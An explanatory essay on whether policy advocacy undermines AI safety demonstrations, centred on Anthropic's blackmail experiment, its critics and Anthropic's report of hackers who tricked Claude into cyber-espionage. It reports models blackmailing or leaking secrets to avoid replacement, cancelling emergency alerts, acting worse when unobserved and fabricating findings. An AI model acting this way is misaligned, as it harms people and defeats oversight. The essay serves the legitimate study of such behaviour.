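# AI Safety Demonstrations Seen as Policy Advocacy: The Cost to Credibility

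## How a policy motive changes the weight of a demonstration

A safety demonstration is an experiment or report published to show that a technology can do harm or behaves dangerously. In artificial intelligence (AI), the companies that build the systems often publish these demonstrations, and some of them also ask governments for new rules. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in 2025 that one of them had blackmailed a fictional executive in a simulated office to stop him from shutting it down. A member of the company's alignment-science team, which studies whether AI systems do what their makers intend, later told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the exercise was to have "something to describe to policymakers", with results "visceral enough to land with people". The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the remark on his blog.

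Someone who already distrusted the experiment could take the remark as a confession, while someone else could take it as a plain account of why people do safety research at all. Neither reading shows whether the model did what Anthropic reported. A policy motive can change how people receive a result without making the result wrong, but it is easy to mistake evidence of a motive for evidence of an error.

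Regulatory advocacy is arguing for or against a particular law, rule or government action, whether the advocate is a company lobbying against a licensing scheme or a scientist calling for one. An audience that perceives such a motive may believe a finding less, or trust its source or the whole field less. That loss is a credibility cost. Discounting is giving a finding less weight because of who reports it or why. Neither term implies that the audience is mistaken, since a reader is right to discount a rigged experiment. A reader who discounts a sound experiment loses knowledge, but the source bears a credibility cost in both cases.

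### Purpose, funding, timing and demands

A complaint about "motive" can refer to at least four different facts, and some matter more than others in judging the quality of the experiment.

The researchers' purpose is what they hope the finding will do. It exists before the experiment starts, so it can influence which behaviour they look for and how long they keep looking. Outsiders rarely see it. In the blackmail case, a journalist reported one employee's account of the purpose, while Anthropic's published report, *Agentic Misalignment*, gives early warning of future risks as the reason for the work. Both accounts may well be true, since people on the same team can want an experiment for different reasons.

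The funder's interest is what the paying organisation stands to gain or lose. A researcher who never thinks about policy can still work for a firm with a large stake in it. It is unclear whether an AI company would gain or lose from evidence that its product blackmails people. The evidence could put customers off, but it could also support rules that a large firm can afford to follow and its smaller rivals cannot. That would be regulatory capture, in which a firm shapes rules to serve itself.

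The timing of a release is also relevant. The blackmail result first appeared in a 120-page "system card", the safety report that accompanies a new model, which Fortune (2025) reports was released just after the launch of Claude Opus 4. The product launch seems enough to explain the timing. Timing cannot alter data that researchers have already collected, but a deadline can lead them to skip checks, and an organisation with several finished studies can choose to release the one that best fits current events.

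Policy demands printed beside a result are the most visible sign of a policy motive. Anthropic's summary of its findings, for example, includes a line on the importance of transparency from AI developers. Readers can ignore such a line without losing any information about the experiment. It is also weak evidence about how researchers ran the experiment, because people who find what they take to be a danger usually want something done about it, so the demand may be a consequence of the finding. Readers have more reason to question decisions about which runs to publish than printed demands.

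### Why a motive matters, and what it cannot do

A motive matters to a rational reader because the reader sees only part of what the researchers did. The most serious worry is selective reporting, in which researchers publish the attempts that gave the result they wanted and leave out the others. They can do this without lying, since every run they publish can be genuine.

Researchers also choose the scenario. Anthropic disclosed that it had structured its prompts to imply that the harmful act was the only way for the model to protect its goals. Background emails suggested, for example, that colleagues had already tried honest persuasion and failed. Anthropic's reason was that a single type of misbehaviour is easier to measure and to compare across models. But a researcher hoping for a different result could have included a helpful compliance department in the scenario, and might have reported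 much less alarming behaviour. A motive can also affect how researchers describe the result. "The model attempted blackmail" and "the model wrote a threatening email in a scenario that left it few other options" can describe the same transcript.

A policy motive does not refute a result. Rejecting a claim because of its source, without examining the grounds for it, is the genetic fallacy. Suppose a researcher ran an experiment purely to frighten legislators. The prompts and the model's outputs would be the same as if she had run it out of curiosity, and whether another laboratory running the same code got a similar rate of blackmail would not depend on her motive. Accepting a claim because its source is disinterested is the same fallacy, since a researcher with no stake in the result can still misgrade a transcript.

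Whether discounting a demonstration for its motive is reasonable or fallacious depends on how much the reader must take on trust. Anthropic released the code for its blackmail experiments, so anyone with access to the models can check the central observation, and the motive matters little there. It matters more for the number of scenarios the team tried and abandoned, which outsiders can learn only from the team. When a company reports an incident from its own private logs, readers must trust the company for nearly everything, so a motive ought to count for a lot.

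### Suspected bias in the psychology of persuasion

Ordinary listeners make such distinctions without any training in logic. In an experiment published in 1978, the social psychologists Eagly, Wood and Chaiken separated two kinds of suspicion. Wood (1978), in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, a master's thesis that Eagly supervised, describes the design. Participants read about a small town whose main industry was polluting a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk ruining the river for good. The experimenters described the issue so that participants began with neutral opinions. A lawyer running for mayor then gave a pro-environment speech. The experimenters varied whether he had earlier been affiliated with industry or with environmental interests, and whether his listeners were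 company workers or environmentalists together with businessmen who depended on tourism.

The lawyer's past could make participants suspect a knowledge bias, meaning that his own picture of the facts was skewed. The views of his listeners could make participants suspect a reporting bias, meaning that he was unwilling to say what he really believed. Participants who heard a former environmental advocate take the environmental side thought him sincere, but they judged his position less valid, and he persuaded them less than a speaker whose background pointed the other way. When the speech matched what the crowd wanted to hear, participants thought the speaker insincere and again found him unpersuasive.

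In safety demonstrations, a researcher who has worried about dangerous AI for a decade invites suspicion of knowledge bias, while a company executive before a legislative committee invites suspicion of reporting bias. Proof of good faith helps the executive but not the researcher, because an audience can believe she is sincere and still suspect that ten years of worry have taught her to see danger in an ambiguous transcript.

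Wood draws the mechanism from the psychologist Harold Kelley's work on how people explain behaviour. If a speaker's background or the pressure of the occasion already explains why they took a position, listeners have less reason to think they took it because it is true. Truth becomes a more plausible explanation when the speaker argues against what background and pressure would favour. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams tested such a case in 1966. In their experiment, summarised in the Rozenberg Quarterly textbook chapter *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*, a criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement proved very persuasive. His argument was a statement against interest, a claim that people often believe more because it goes against the speaker's own interests. Wood lists the experiment among nine studies in which speakers who defied expectations generally seemed more honest and changed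 more minds than speakers who met them.

There is better evidence that speakers gain credibility by taking an unexpected position than that they lose it by taking an expected one. Wood reports a 1968 experiment by Koeske and Crano that included a comparison speaker about whom participants had no expectations. The speaker who took the expected position was slightly less credible than this comparison speaker but equally persuasive. A gap between expected and unexpected speakers could therefore come largely from the unexpected speaker's gain. Wood also notes that few of the earlier studies had measured what participants expected, and that the predicted effects did not always appear. She predicted that the gain would be limited too, because listeners who find a position unacceptable will suspect any speaker who takes it of bias, rather than conclude that the speaker takes it because it is true.

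The idea is also difficult to apply to AI companies, because a statement against interest gains credibility only if the audience agrees about what the interest is. *Fortune*'s writer called Anthropic's disclosure about its own model "transparent", asked for similar disclosures from other companies, and worried that a backlash would discourage them. That reading makes sense if Anthropic's interest is in selling a well-behaved product. A reader who thinks the company gains from regulation, or from a reputation for building powerful machines, would see the same disclosure as advertising. Both readers could apply Kelley's reasoning correctly, yet one would give the disclosure more weight and the other less.

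Suspected bias can also matter more when the source is an expert. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, ran five experiments in which people estimated the value of hypothetical used cars. Participants had the car's listed "blue book" value, estimates from people who had examined the car, or both. The examiners varied in mechanical skill and were friends of the buyer, friends of the seller, or neutral. Expertise amplified the effect of the source's bias. The model that predicted this result treats bias as a shift in the estimate itself, which the judge then averages with other information. In an invented example, the book value is $1,000, a friend of the seller says $1,400, and the judge corrects this to $1,200 because of the friendship. If the friend knows little about cars and gets the same weight as the book, the average is $1,100, compared with $1,200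 for a neutral novice. If the friend is a mechanic with three times the book's weight, the average is $1,150, compared with $1,300 for a neutral mechanic. The suspected bias lowers the average by $100 for the novice and $150 for the mechanic. By analogy, a suspected motive may do the most harm to the credibility of the laboratories that know most about AI models, though applying experiments on used cars to AI policy is an extrapolation.

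Nor does discounting necessarily last. Hovland and Weiss (1951) found that people discounted material from untrustworthy sources at first, and that the discount faded with time. One explanation that they set out to examine was that people are initially suspicious of a communicator's motives and later lose the connection between the message and its source. A vivid demonstration might thus keep its influence long after the argument about its motives has died down, which is good news if the demonstration was sound and bad news otherwise. (Later survey experiments have tested the effect of policy advocacy on trust in scientists directly.)

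### How much belief should move

The rational part of discounting can be put into numbers. Take the claim that a certain AI model does harm in ordinary use, and suppose that a reader gives it a probability of 20% before seeing any test. The researchers announce one test in advance. It comes out positive 80% of the time if the claim is true and 10% of the time if the claim is false, since even a model that is harmless in daily use may misbehave in a strange enough setting. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, a positive result gives

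(0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.16 / 0.24 ≈ 67%.

Now suppose that the researchers try 20 independent scenarios and publish only a success. If the claim is true, they are almost certain to find one. If it is false, the chance that all 20 come out negative is 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 12%, so they will still have a success to publish about 88% of the time. The reader should then believe the claim with probability

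0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.878) ≈ 22%.

The published experiment could be identical in the two cases, down to the last word of the transcript. Most of the damage comes early in the search:

| Scenarios tried, with only a success published | Belief after the published success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 56% |
| 5 | 38% |
| 10 | 28% |
| 20 | 22% |

Usually the audience does not know whether the researchers ran a single test or a search of 20. If it thinks the two are equally likely, the chance of a published success is 0.90 when the claim is true (the average of 0.80 and almost 1) and 0.489 when it is false (the average of 0.10 and 0.878). Belief in the claim then rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.391), or about 32%. This is well below the midpoint between 67% (for a single test) and 22% (for a search), because a search produces publishable successes far more often than a single test does, so hearing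 of a success raises the probability that a search took place from 50% to about 79%.

A policy motive can legitimately reduce the weight of a demonstration because it can raise the probability that the researchers kept looking until they found something. It is not direct evidence about the model. Even fairly mild suspicion makes a substantial difference, since a reader who sees only a one in ten chance of a hidden search should be about 54% confident in the result instead of 67%. This reduction also affects honest researchers who ran a single test.

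The arithmetic also limits how far a reader should discount a demonstration. However many scenarios the researchers tried, belief does not fall below its starting point of 20%, even if the reader regards the report as worthless. A reader who ends up thinking the model safer because an advocate called it dangerous has usually committed the genetic fallacy. The one reasonable exception is when a well-funded group with every reason to find strong evidence publishes only weak evidence, which suggests that it found nothing stronger.

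The harm in this example comes more from the missing record than from the search. A reader who saw all 20 results would expect about 16 successes if the claim were true and about two if it were false. Nine or more would raise belief in the claim and eight or fewer would lower it, so evidence that looked nearly worthless as a single published success would often settle the matter if the researchers reported it in full. These figures assume that the attempts are independent. Twenty small variations on one scenario amount to far fewer than 20 separate attempts. On the other hand, researchers who adjust each scenario after the last one fails may reach a success more than 88% of the time even when the claim is false.

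### Existence claims and frequency claims

The claim in the calculation was a frequency claim: it concerned how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use. An existence claim states only that the behaviour can occur in at least one setting. Heavy searching ruined the evidence for the frequency claim, but it is a good way to establish an existence claim.

The reason is false positives. A model that is harmless in daily use can fail a contrived test, so each extra scenario gives the frequency claim another chance to look true when it is false. But if there is no setting in which a model attempts blackmail, a search can produce a false positive only through a mistake, such as a misgraded transcript. If such a mistake happens once in 1,000 scenarios, the risk over 20 scenarios is about 2%. If a search of 20 has an even chance of finding the behaviour when it does exist, one published success raises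 a reader's confidence that it exists from 20% to about 86%, and rerunning the published scenario can remove most of the remaining doubt. People who look for flaws in software work the same way, and no one asks how many harmless inputs they tried before they found one that crashed the program.

An existence claim can still be trivial. A model that blackmails someone on its user's orders shows little more than obedience, so how informative the result is depends on what the researchers left out of the instructions and whether a similar situation could arise in real life. Anthropic's claim was somewhat informative by this standard, because the company had trained its models to refuse harmful acts and never told them to blackmail anyone.

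Percentages make the two kinds of claim easy to confuse. Anthropic recorded a blackmail rate of 96% for Claude Opus 4 over 100 runs of the main text-based version of its experiment. That is the frequency within one constructed scenario. To estimate how often the scenario would lead to blackmail in ordinary use, one has to multiply that rate by the share of ordinary use that resembles the scenario, which the experiment did not measure. If that share were one task in ten million, a system that handled a billion tasks a day would meet the situation 100 times a day and attempt blackmail about 96 times. The 96% rate is also compatible with nothing like the scenario ever coming up, in which case the scenario would lead to no blackmail attempts.

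Retellings of a demonstration tend to leave out its setting. *Fortune* noted headlines in which the model "will scheme" and had "resorted to blackmail". In a legal commentary that first appeared in *Lawfare*, Salib mentions simulations but describes the research as a test of the models' "propensity" to carry out malicious plans, a word that suggests a standing tendency. Anthropic's own report also uses the word, but states that the company knew of no such behaviour in real deployments. A reader who takes away a claim about how often the behaviour occurs, and later hears that the researchers searched for their scenario with policymakers in mind, has good reason to move from something like 67% towards 22%. The same reader may then also reject the claim that the behaviour can occur at all, although the search did nothing to weaken it.

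## Anthropic's blackmail experiment

Anthropic first published the blackmail result in May 2025, as one of many findings in the safety report for Claude Opus 4. In June the company made it the centre of a separate study, *Agentic Misalignment*, which ran the same kind of test on models from other developers. Most of the later argument concerns the June study.

### The scenario and the results

The test took place at a fictional company called Summit Bridge, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The model worked there as an assistant with access to the company's email. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reports that Claude Opus 4 read messages showing that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an extramarital affair. The researchers encouraged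 the model to consider the long-term consequences of its responses. It could accept its replacement or threaten to expose the affair unless the engineer backed down.

In the June study, the man with the secret was the chief technology officer, and the researchers had worked hard to rule out milder responses. In remarks that the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, lead author Aengus Lynch wrote that getting models to blackmail anyone "wasn't trivial", so the team kept adding detail. Besides the failed appeals by colleagues, the script included an unreachable chief executive and an imminent deadline for the replacement.

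Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*, wrote of the May result only that the model "often" turned to blackmail. Improve the News' *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 Found to Blackmail Developers in Tests* puts the rate at 84%. In June, the rate was 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. These are five of the 16 models Anthropic tested, so they do not give a typical rate for the group. The rise from 84% to 96% is more likely due to the team changing the script than to Claude Opus 4 getting worse in a month.

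Some models did harm without making a threat. Lynch mentions that Claude emailed the officer's wife about the affair, and that Gemini forwarded the incriminating messages to the whole staff. The team also wrote a scenario in which a model could leak confidential information to a rival firm, and another in which it could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Nolan reports that most models cancelled the alert when they faced both a threat of replacement and a conflict between their goal and the executive's plans.

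The researchers also asked Claude whether it thought the situation was real or a test. According to Lynch, it blackmailed 55% of the time when it concluded the situation was real and 6.5% of the time when it concluded it was a test. The overall rate in this version was therefore at most 55%, far below 96%. Asking this may have made the model more cautious.

The gap is hard to interpret because the researchers did not assign Claude's belief about whether the scenario was real. Whatever made the model suspicious in some runs may also have made it refuse. Lynch's interpretation was that models seem to behave worse when they think nobody is watching, in which case safety tests would understate the problem. The model also blackmailed much less often when it recognised the fiction, which is evidence against the idea that it was only playing along, since playing along should have produced more blackmail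 in those runs. A sceptic can still answer that the model said "this is real" as part of the role it was playing.

### Claims, disclaimers and purposes

Because models from different providers behaved alike, Anthropic's researchers saw the behaviour as a sign of "a more fundamental risk from agentic large language models" rather than a quirk of one company's models. Agentic models are those that pursue goals with some independence. In its announcement, which thezvi quotes, the company attributed the blackmail to "deliberate strategic reasoning" and said the models knew it was unethical. It also stressed that they had been given harmless business instructions. This is accurate, but the pressure on the models came mostly from the emails.

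The researchers also acknowledged that they had forced the models into "binary choices between failure and harm", and that real deployments usually leave a model room to raise its concerns or find another way. They called the emergency-alert scenario "extremely contrived" and thought its events were even less likely to occur together than those in the blackmail scenario.

These statements are consistent. Similar behaviour from several developers' models is good evidence that the cause is not peculiar to Claude, but not that the models would behave the same way in a different scenario. A reader who hears of a "fundamental risk" will probably assume that they would.

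The remark about policymakers became more widely known in March 2026, when Willison posted it. The speaker also wanted to make the risk "actually salient in practice" for people who had never considered it. Both aims come from one unnamed employee's account of work that several people designed, not from a statement of company policy.

Named researchers gave other reasons in 2025. Lynch said the team was publishing to alert the AI field before the behaviour appeared in real use. Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher at Anthropic, described the work as red-teaming, a deliberate search for situations in which a model misbehaves despite its safety training. He said the goal was just an existence proof.

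Each of these aims would have led the team to search hard for a failure, but only the wish to reach policymakers does much to explain the choice of blackmail. A tester who only wanted to find a flaw in the safety training could have used a scenario in which the model falsifies a spreadsheet, whereas a legislator would understand blackmail over an affair without explanation. Choosing such a vivid harm may have reduced Anthropic's credibility somewhat, because a plot that could come from a television drama looks written for effect.

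### Sacks and the 200 prompts

David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, attacked the study on television in April 2026. As the White House's AI czar, he had earlier accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. In Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, he said the researchers had to iterate on the prompt "over 200 times" to get a headline-grabbing result. He added that blackmail was the only logical outcome of the set-up, that the model was following a form of instruction and not scheming, and that a year later nobody had seen such behaviour "in the wild".

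Sacks's figure of 200 plausibly comes from Lynch's announcement of the results, in which he wrote that he had been "iterating hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude". Fox Business gives no source for the figure, and Lynch gave no exact number, so 200 may be only a guess at what he meant. But the substance of the charge is correct, and Lynch, the lead author, had volunteered it himself.

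If Anthropic had claimed that Claude often blackmails people in ordinary use, the charge would nearly defeat that claim. The 96% is the blackmail rate in a script chosen after a long search for scripts that produced blackmail. As the earlier calculation on repeated attempts shows, finding such a script is weak evidence of how often the behaviour occurs. To estimate how hard the behaviour was to elicit, one would want the discarded drafts and the blackmail rate for each.

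The charge barely weakens the claim that there are situations in which a model will commit blackmail, because a team that needs 200 drafts to find one has still found it. The number of drafts also suggests that the model's safety training held up against most of what the researchers tried.

Sacks also left out what happened after the search. According to Lynch, the team had optimised its prompts for one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the same prompts then worked unchanged on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and DeepSeek R1. Statisticians take a similar precaution when they fit an equation to half their data and check it against the other half. Hundreds of rounds of tuning could have produced a script that relied on some quirk of Claude's training, but such a script would be very unlikely to work on four other models. thezvi puts a lot of weight on this result, I think reasonably.

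The precaution addresses the choice of model but not the choice of scenario. Gemini received the script that the search had selected, and if that script works by leaving any model little choice, it will work on Gemini too.

However, the model could also logically have let the company replace it, and GPT-4.1 refrained from blackmail in a fifth of its runs. Blackmail follows logically only if a system already cares more about its own survival or its task than about the harm to its victim. The experiment was meant to test whether the models would act on such priorities.

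The same Fox Business article contains an error in the opposite direction. Betsy Atkins, who chairs Google Cloud's advisory board, said that every model had "burrowed into systems" it had no authority to enter, but in the blackmail test the researchers had given the model access to the email. Anyone who had learned of the study from Atkins would have found Sacks's comments a useful correction, and might then have dismissed the part of her account that was true.

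Sacks also has a policy interest. He has blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he believes is hurting start-ups. But this interest is no better a reason to reject his account of the prompts than Anthropic's interests are to reject the transcripts.

### A more realistic office

Sacks's remark about instructions deserves more attention than his number. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who has no evident stake in regulation, had already tested a similar claim. He called the study "deeply, offensively unserious", as thezvi reports. The emails were full of odd coincidences, and nearly everything in them pointed to the same crisis. He later explained that his main objection was the lack of a threat model, meaning an account of what real situation would produce similar inputs and how the model's response would then do harm. Without one, he could not tell what the scenario's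 real-life equivalent would be, or whether the model's behaviour would be wrong in it.

Hubinger agreed that the scenario was unrealistic and said that Anthropic had made this clear. He argued that the failure still mattered because the company does not want its models to blackmail people even in far-fetched situations. He added that no one had asked the model to do harm, so this was not a jailbreak, in which a user tricks a model into obeying a harmful request. He granted that the model was probably continuing the text as such a story would usually go, and perhaps took it for fiction. But he said that all of a language model's behaviour comes from predicting text, and that nobody can be sure a model never takes ordinary work for fiction. He described the research as an early step in a search between fictional scenarios that produce misbehaviour and realistic ones that do not, and invited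 critics to find better examples.

Nostalgebraist wrote three variants of the scenario and ran each ten times on Claude Opus 4. He changed the threatened replacement to a routine business decision to use OpenAI's o3 model for one product feature. He made the staff more professional and removed the suspicious rush. He also changed the surname of the officer's lover, because Claude kept guessing that she was related to the chief executive, and he left the affair out of one variant.

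Nostalgebraist saw blackmail in one of 30 runs, or one of 20 without the variant that offered no secret to exploit, though he thought he might have missed one or two veiled attempts. Yet Claude accepted the change without trying to subvert it in only about half of the runs. In others it leaked the affair to colleagues or invented technical problems to make the switch look unsafe. In its written reasoning, it often described the change as something like its own death. Nostalgebraist found this "much more alarming" than the original results because he could imagine a customer sending Claude similar material. His finding is also more persuasive because he had scorned the study, much as Wood's account of unexpected positions would predict.

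Then he deleted the passage in the instructions that told the model to consider what its situation implied for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals". In ten runs of one variant, the self-preservation disappeared. When he deleted it from Anthropic's original scenario, the blackmail continued, consistent with what Lynch had reported.

Ten runs is a small sample, and a behaviour with a true rate of 25% would fail to appear in it about 6% of the time. Still, the results suggest that the cues add up, since Anthropic's emails led to blackmail without the passage and the milder emails did so only with it. Sacks was therefore partly right that wording drove the behaviour, though a sentence about continuing to pursue goals is very different from an order to blackmail someone. The rerun also shows that the 96% rate generalises poorly. A few changes that made the scenario more realistic cut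 the blackmail rate to around 5%, while a broader and less dramatic kind of misconduct remained common.

### The comparison with ape language research

A more systematic criticism came in July 2025 from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compared research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers collected such examples without asking how often they would occur by chance. Herbert Terrace then recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee Nim and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Funding for the field collapsed after he published.

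Summerfield and colleagues want better evidence about scheming because they take the risk seriously. They do not argue that it is impossible, or even unlikely in future models. They also raise the question of motive. Most safety researchers are sincerely worried about AI, and a small, close-knit group wrote most of the papers, so its members may over-interpret what they see. The critics suspect bias rather than dishonesty, and they examine the methods instead of relying on that suspicion.

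Their first complaint is about anecdotes. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-4 described the model deceiving a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who retell the story seldom mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and had operated the web browser for the model. Hubinger broadly accepted the point. He thought an anecdote could show that a behavior was possible but not how likely it was, and that researchers could not always foresee how the press would use one.

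The second complaint is that many studies lack a hypothesis and a control condition, a comparison run without the factor under test. In one study, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. This could show a worrying ability to hide knowledge, or it could show that models follow instructions. A related complaint is that a menacing cover story can make an unremarkable result seem important. A model might waver between two desserts if a researcher told it to recommend one and then said the other was better. Nobody would find this frightening, but Summerfield and colleagues consider it formally equivalent to many results that other researchers cite as evidence of scheming.

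The critics apply this argument to the blackmail study, saying that its scenario blocked other ways to reach the goal and put strong pressure on the model, so the result reveals little about how the model would act in a less contrived setting. They wrote that Anthropic's researchers "admit" this in supplementary material. Hubinger objected to that word, and the evidence supports him, since journalists were quoting the company's statement about forced choices within days of publication.

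Hubinger argued that the need for controls depends on the aim of the research. Researchers estimating how likely a model is to misbehave in practice need them, he wrote, because it is trivially easy to instruct a model into almost any behaviour. Researchers testing a capability often need them too. Red teams need them least, because they are trying to disprove a universal claim, such as that the model always follows its developer's rules, and a single counterexample is enough.

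This defence applies better to the blackmail runs than to the announcement. Anthropic claimed more than a counterexample. Lynch said that a conflict of goals and a threat of replacement were each sufficient to cause the behaviour. Testing that causal claim requires comparing versions with and without each factor. The researchers made some of these comparisons, and Hubinger notes that the misbehaviour persisted when they removed the goal they had given the model. But the company also inferred a fundamental risk, and the lack of evidence from ordinary settings matters for that inference.

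The sharpest disagreement was over wording. Summerfield and colleagues objected to phrases that attribute beliefs and desires to models, including the blackmail study's description of them as "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions". They compared a model to an actor, whose willingness to betray friends on stage predicts nothing about how he behaves at home. Hubinger thought the comparison supported his side. He argued that if a model plays characters with something like beliefs and desires, it makes sense to describe those, especially for the default assistant character that users meet most often. He added that avoiding such language would make papers much harder for lay readers to understand, with no real scientific benefit.

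Both positions seem defensible among specialists, who know that "the model wants" is shorthand for how a character behaves under certain prompts. Most lay readers do not know this. Wording that makes a paper easy for policymakers to follow can also lead them to think the model has a stable personality with plans, which the experiment did not establish.

### Blackmail outside the laboratory

Sacks's remaining argument was that no one had seen the behaviour in real use. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Claude Blackmail Research Shows a Bigger Agentic AI Risk* notes that Anthropic had said the same of its own evidence, so the two sides agreed on the fact but not on what it implied. Lynch's explanation in 2025 was that companies restricted what their agents could do. Many agents could read emails but not send them, or needed a person's approval before acting. If so, the absence of cases was weak evidence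 about how the models would behave with more freedom, because few cases would be expected either way. It was better evidence that the danger to the public was low at the time.

The argument should gain force as companies give agents more freedom, but by 2026 the models had also changed. Anthropic said it had traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. According to Gulf News, the company found that training Claude on examples of good conduct was not enough, and that teaching it why the misconduct was wrong worked better. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) describes experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test also improved its score, but not its results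 on separate audits.

That last result is a reason to be cautious about low blackmail rates in general, since a model can learn to pass the test without learning to behave well in other situations. TyrunDemeg101, a commenter on Hacker News, pointed to a footnote in which Anthropic conceded that newer models may have read about the evaluation during training. A demonstration designed to reach as many people as possible will also reach the web pages used to train later models, which makes it less useful as a test.

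The improvement was not universal either. In one later set of tests, recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic misbehaved in 0–1% of runs, even when told that no human would review their actions, while DeepSeek V3.2 committed blackmail in 94%. A small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, never blackmailed anyone but leaked secrets in 49% of runs, so the absence of blackmail is poor evidence that a model will behave well in other scenarios.

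Lynch has since studied less dramatic misconduct by AI models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers. One co-author works at the UK AI Security Institute, which had published the comparison with ape research.

In August 2026 the institute itself reported 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). None of them was blackmail, and the runs were not a sample of how ordinary customers use AI. But the actions weaken any general claim that models overstep their instructions only in fictional scenarios written by researchers. They do not affect Sacks's narrower statement that no one had seen a model blackmail a real person.

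## Anthropic's reports on AI hacking

Anthropic's warnings about hacking concerned real computers, unlike its blackmail experiment, which was set in a fictional office. For some of the warnings, outsiders had little evidence beyond the company's word. The political quarrel that influenced how people received these warnings had begun earlier, over an essay that contained no new experiment.

### The capture charge of October 2025

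On 13 October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and a former technology journalist, published the text of a conference speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He compared the public to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes. With AI, Clark wrote, the light reveals "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and he said he was "deeply afraid". He offered little new evidence. His main examples were a video-game boat from 2016 that kept setting itself on fire to collect points, and signs that Anthropic's latest model sometimes behaved as though it knew it was a tool.

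Clark also urged people to force AI companies to publish data on whatever the public was anxious about, such as job losses or misbehaving models. He expected a crisis of some kind, and remarked that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". In context, he was arguing for having transparency rules ready beforehand, but a reader who already suspected Anthropic of using fear to get regulation could take the remark as confirmation.

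Sacks replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported. He also blamed the company for state rules that he said were damaging start-ups.

The exchange grew out of a dispute over who should regulate AI. Earlier in 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Anthropic opposed it, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. The company then supported SB 53, a California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, no other major AI company publicly backed the bill, and OpenAI said only after it passed that it could "live with it".

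Clark called the attack "perplexing" and compared transparency rules to the labels on food. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied more fully in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He said he would prefer one federal standard but could not wait for Congress. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

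The exemption is the strongest evidence in the exchange because anyone can look it up. Anthropic's revenue was then $7 billion a year, 14 times the threshold, so the law applied to Anthropic but not to the start-ups that Sacks wanted to protect. A company trying to crush small rivals would have little reason to choose such a law. Sacks could answer that other states might copy the law without the exemption, or that Anthropic can absorb the cost more easily than a firm that has just crossed the threshold. But both answers depend on laws or firms that he did not name.

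Sacks attacked the purpose of talking about the boat catching fire and the model showing signs of knowing what it was, but he did not dispute that either had happened. Critics could already use his phrase when Anthropic later published something that outsiders could dispute on the facts.

### The espionage report

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says that in mid-September the company detected hackers using Claude to break into other organisations' systems. Anthropic had "high confidence" that they worked for a Chinese state-sponsored group. They targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The hackers tricked Claude into believing that it was helping with defensive security tests.

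The claim that AI had done 80–90% of the tactical work drew the most attention. Anthropic believed the attack was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention. However, the percentage measures effort, and people still made the most important decisions, including choosing the targets and approving the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operators worked for two to ten minutes, during which they decided to go ahead.

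Anthropic openly acknowledged in its full report that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data", a large weakness that forced the hackers to check its work. In a shorter version for general readers, Anthropic wrote that Claude "didn't always work perfectly" and "occasionally" made things up. It also wrote there that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Haste could explain both discrepancies, but they made the attack sound more formidable to general readers, who were the least able to notice them.

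Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, responded by calling for tougher AI regulation. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". According to The Stack, LeCun said Anthropic was "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that open-source models would be "regulated out of existence". Meta was one of the companies that released open models, which anyone can download and run.

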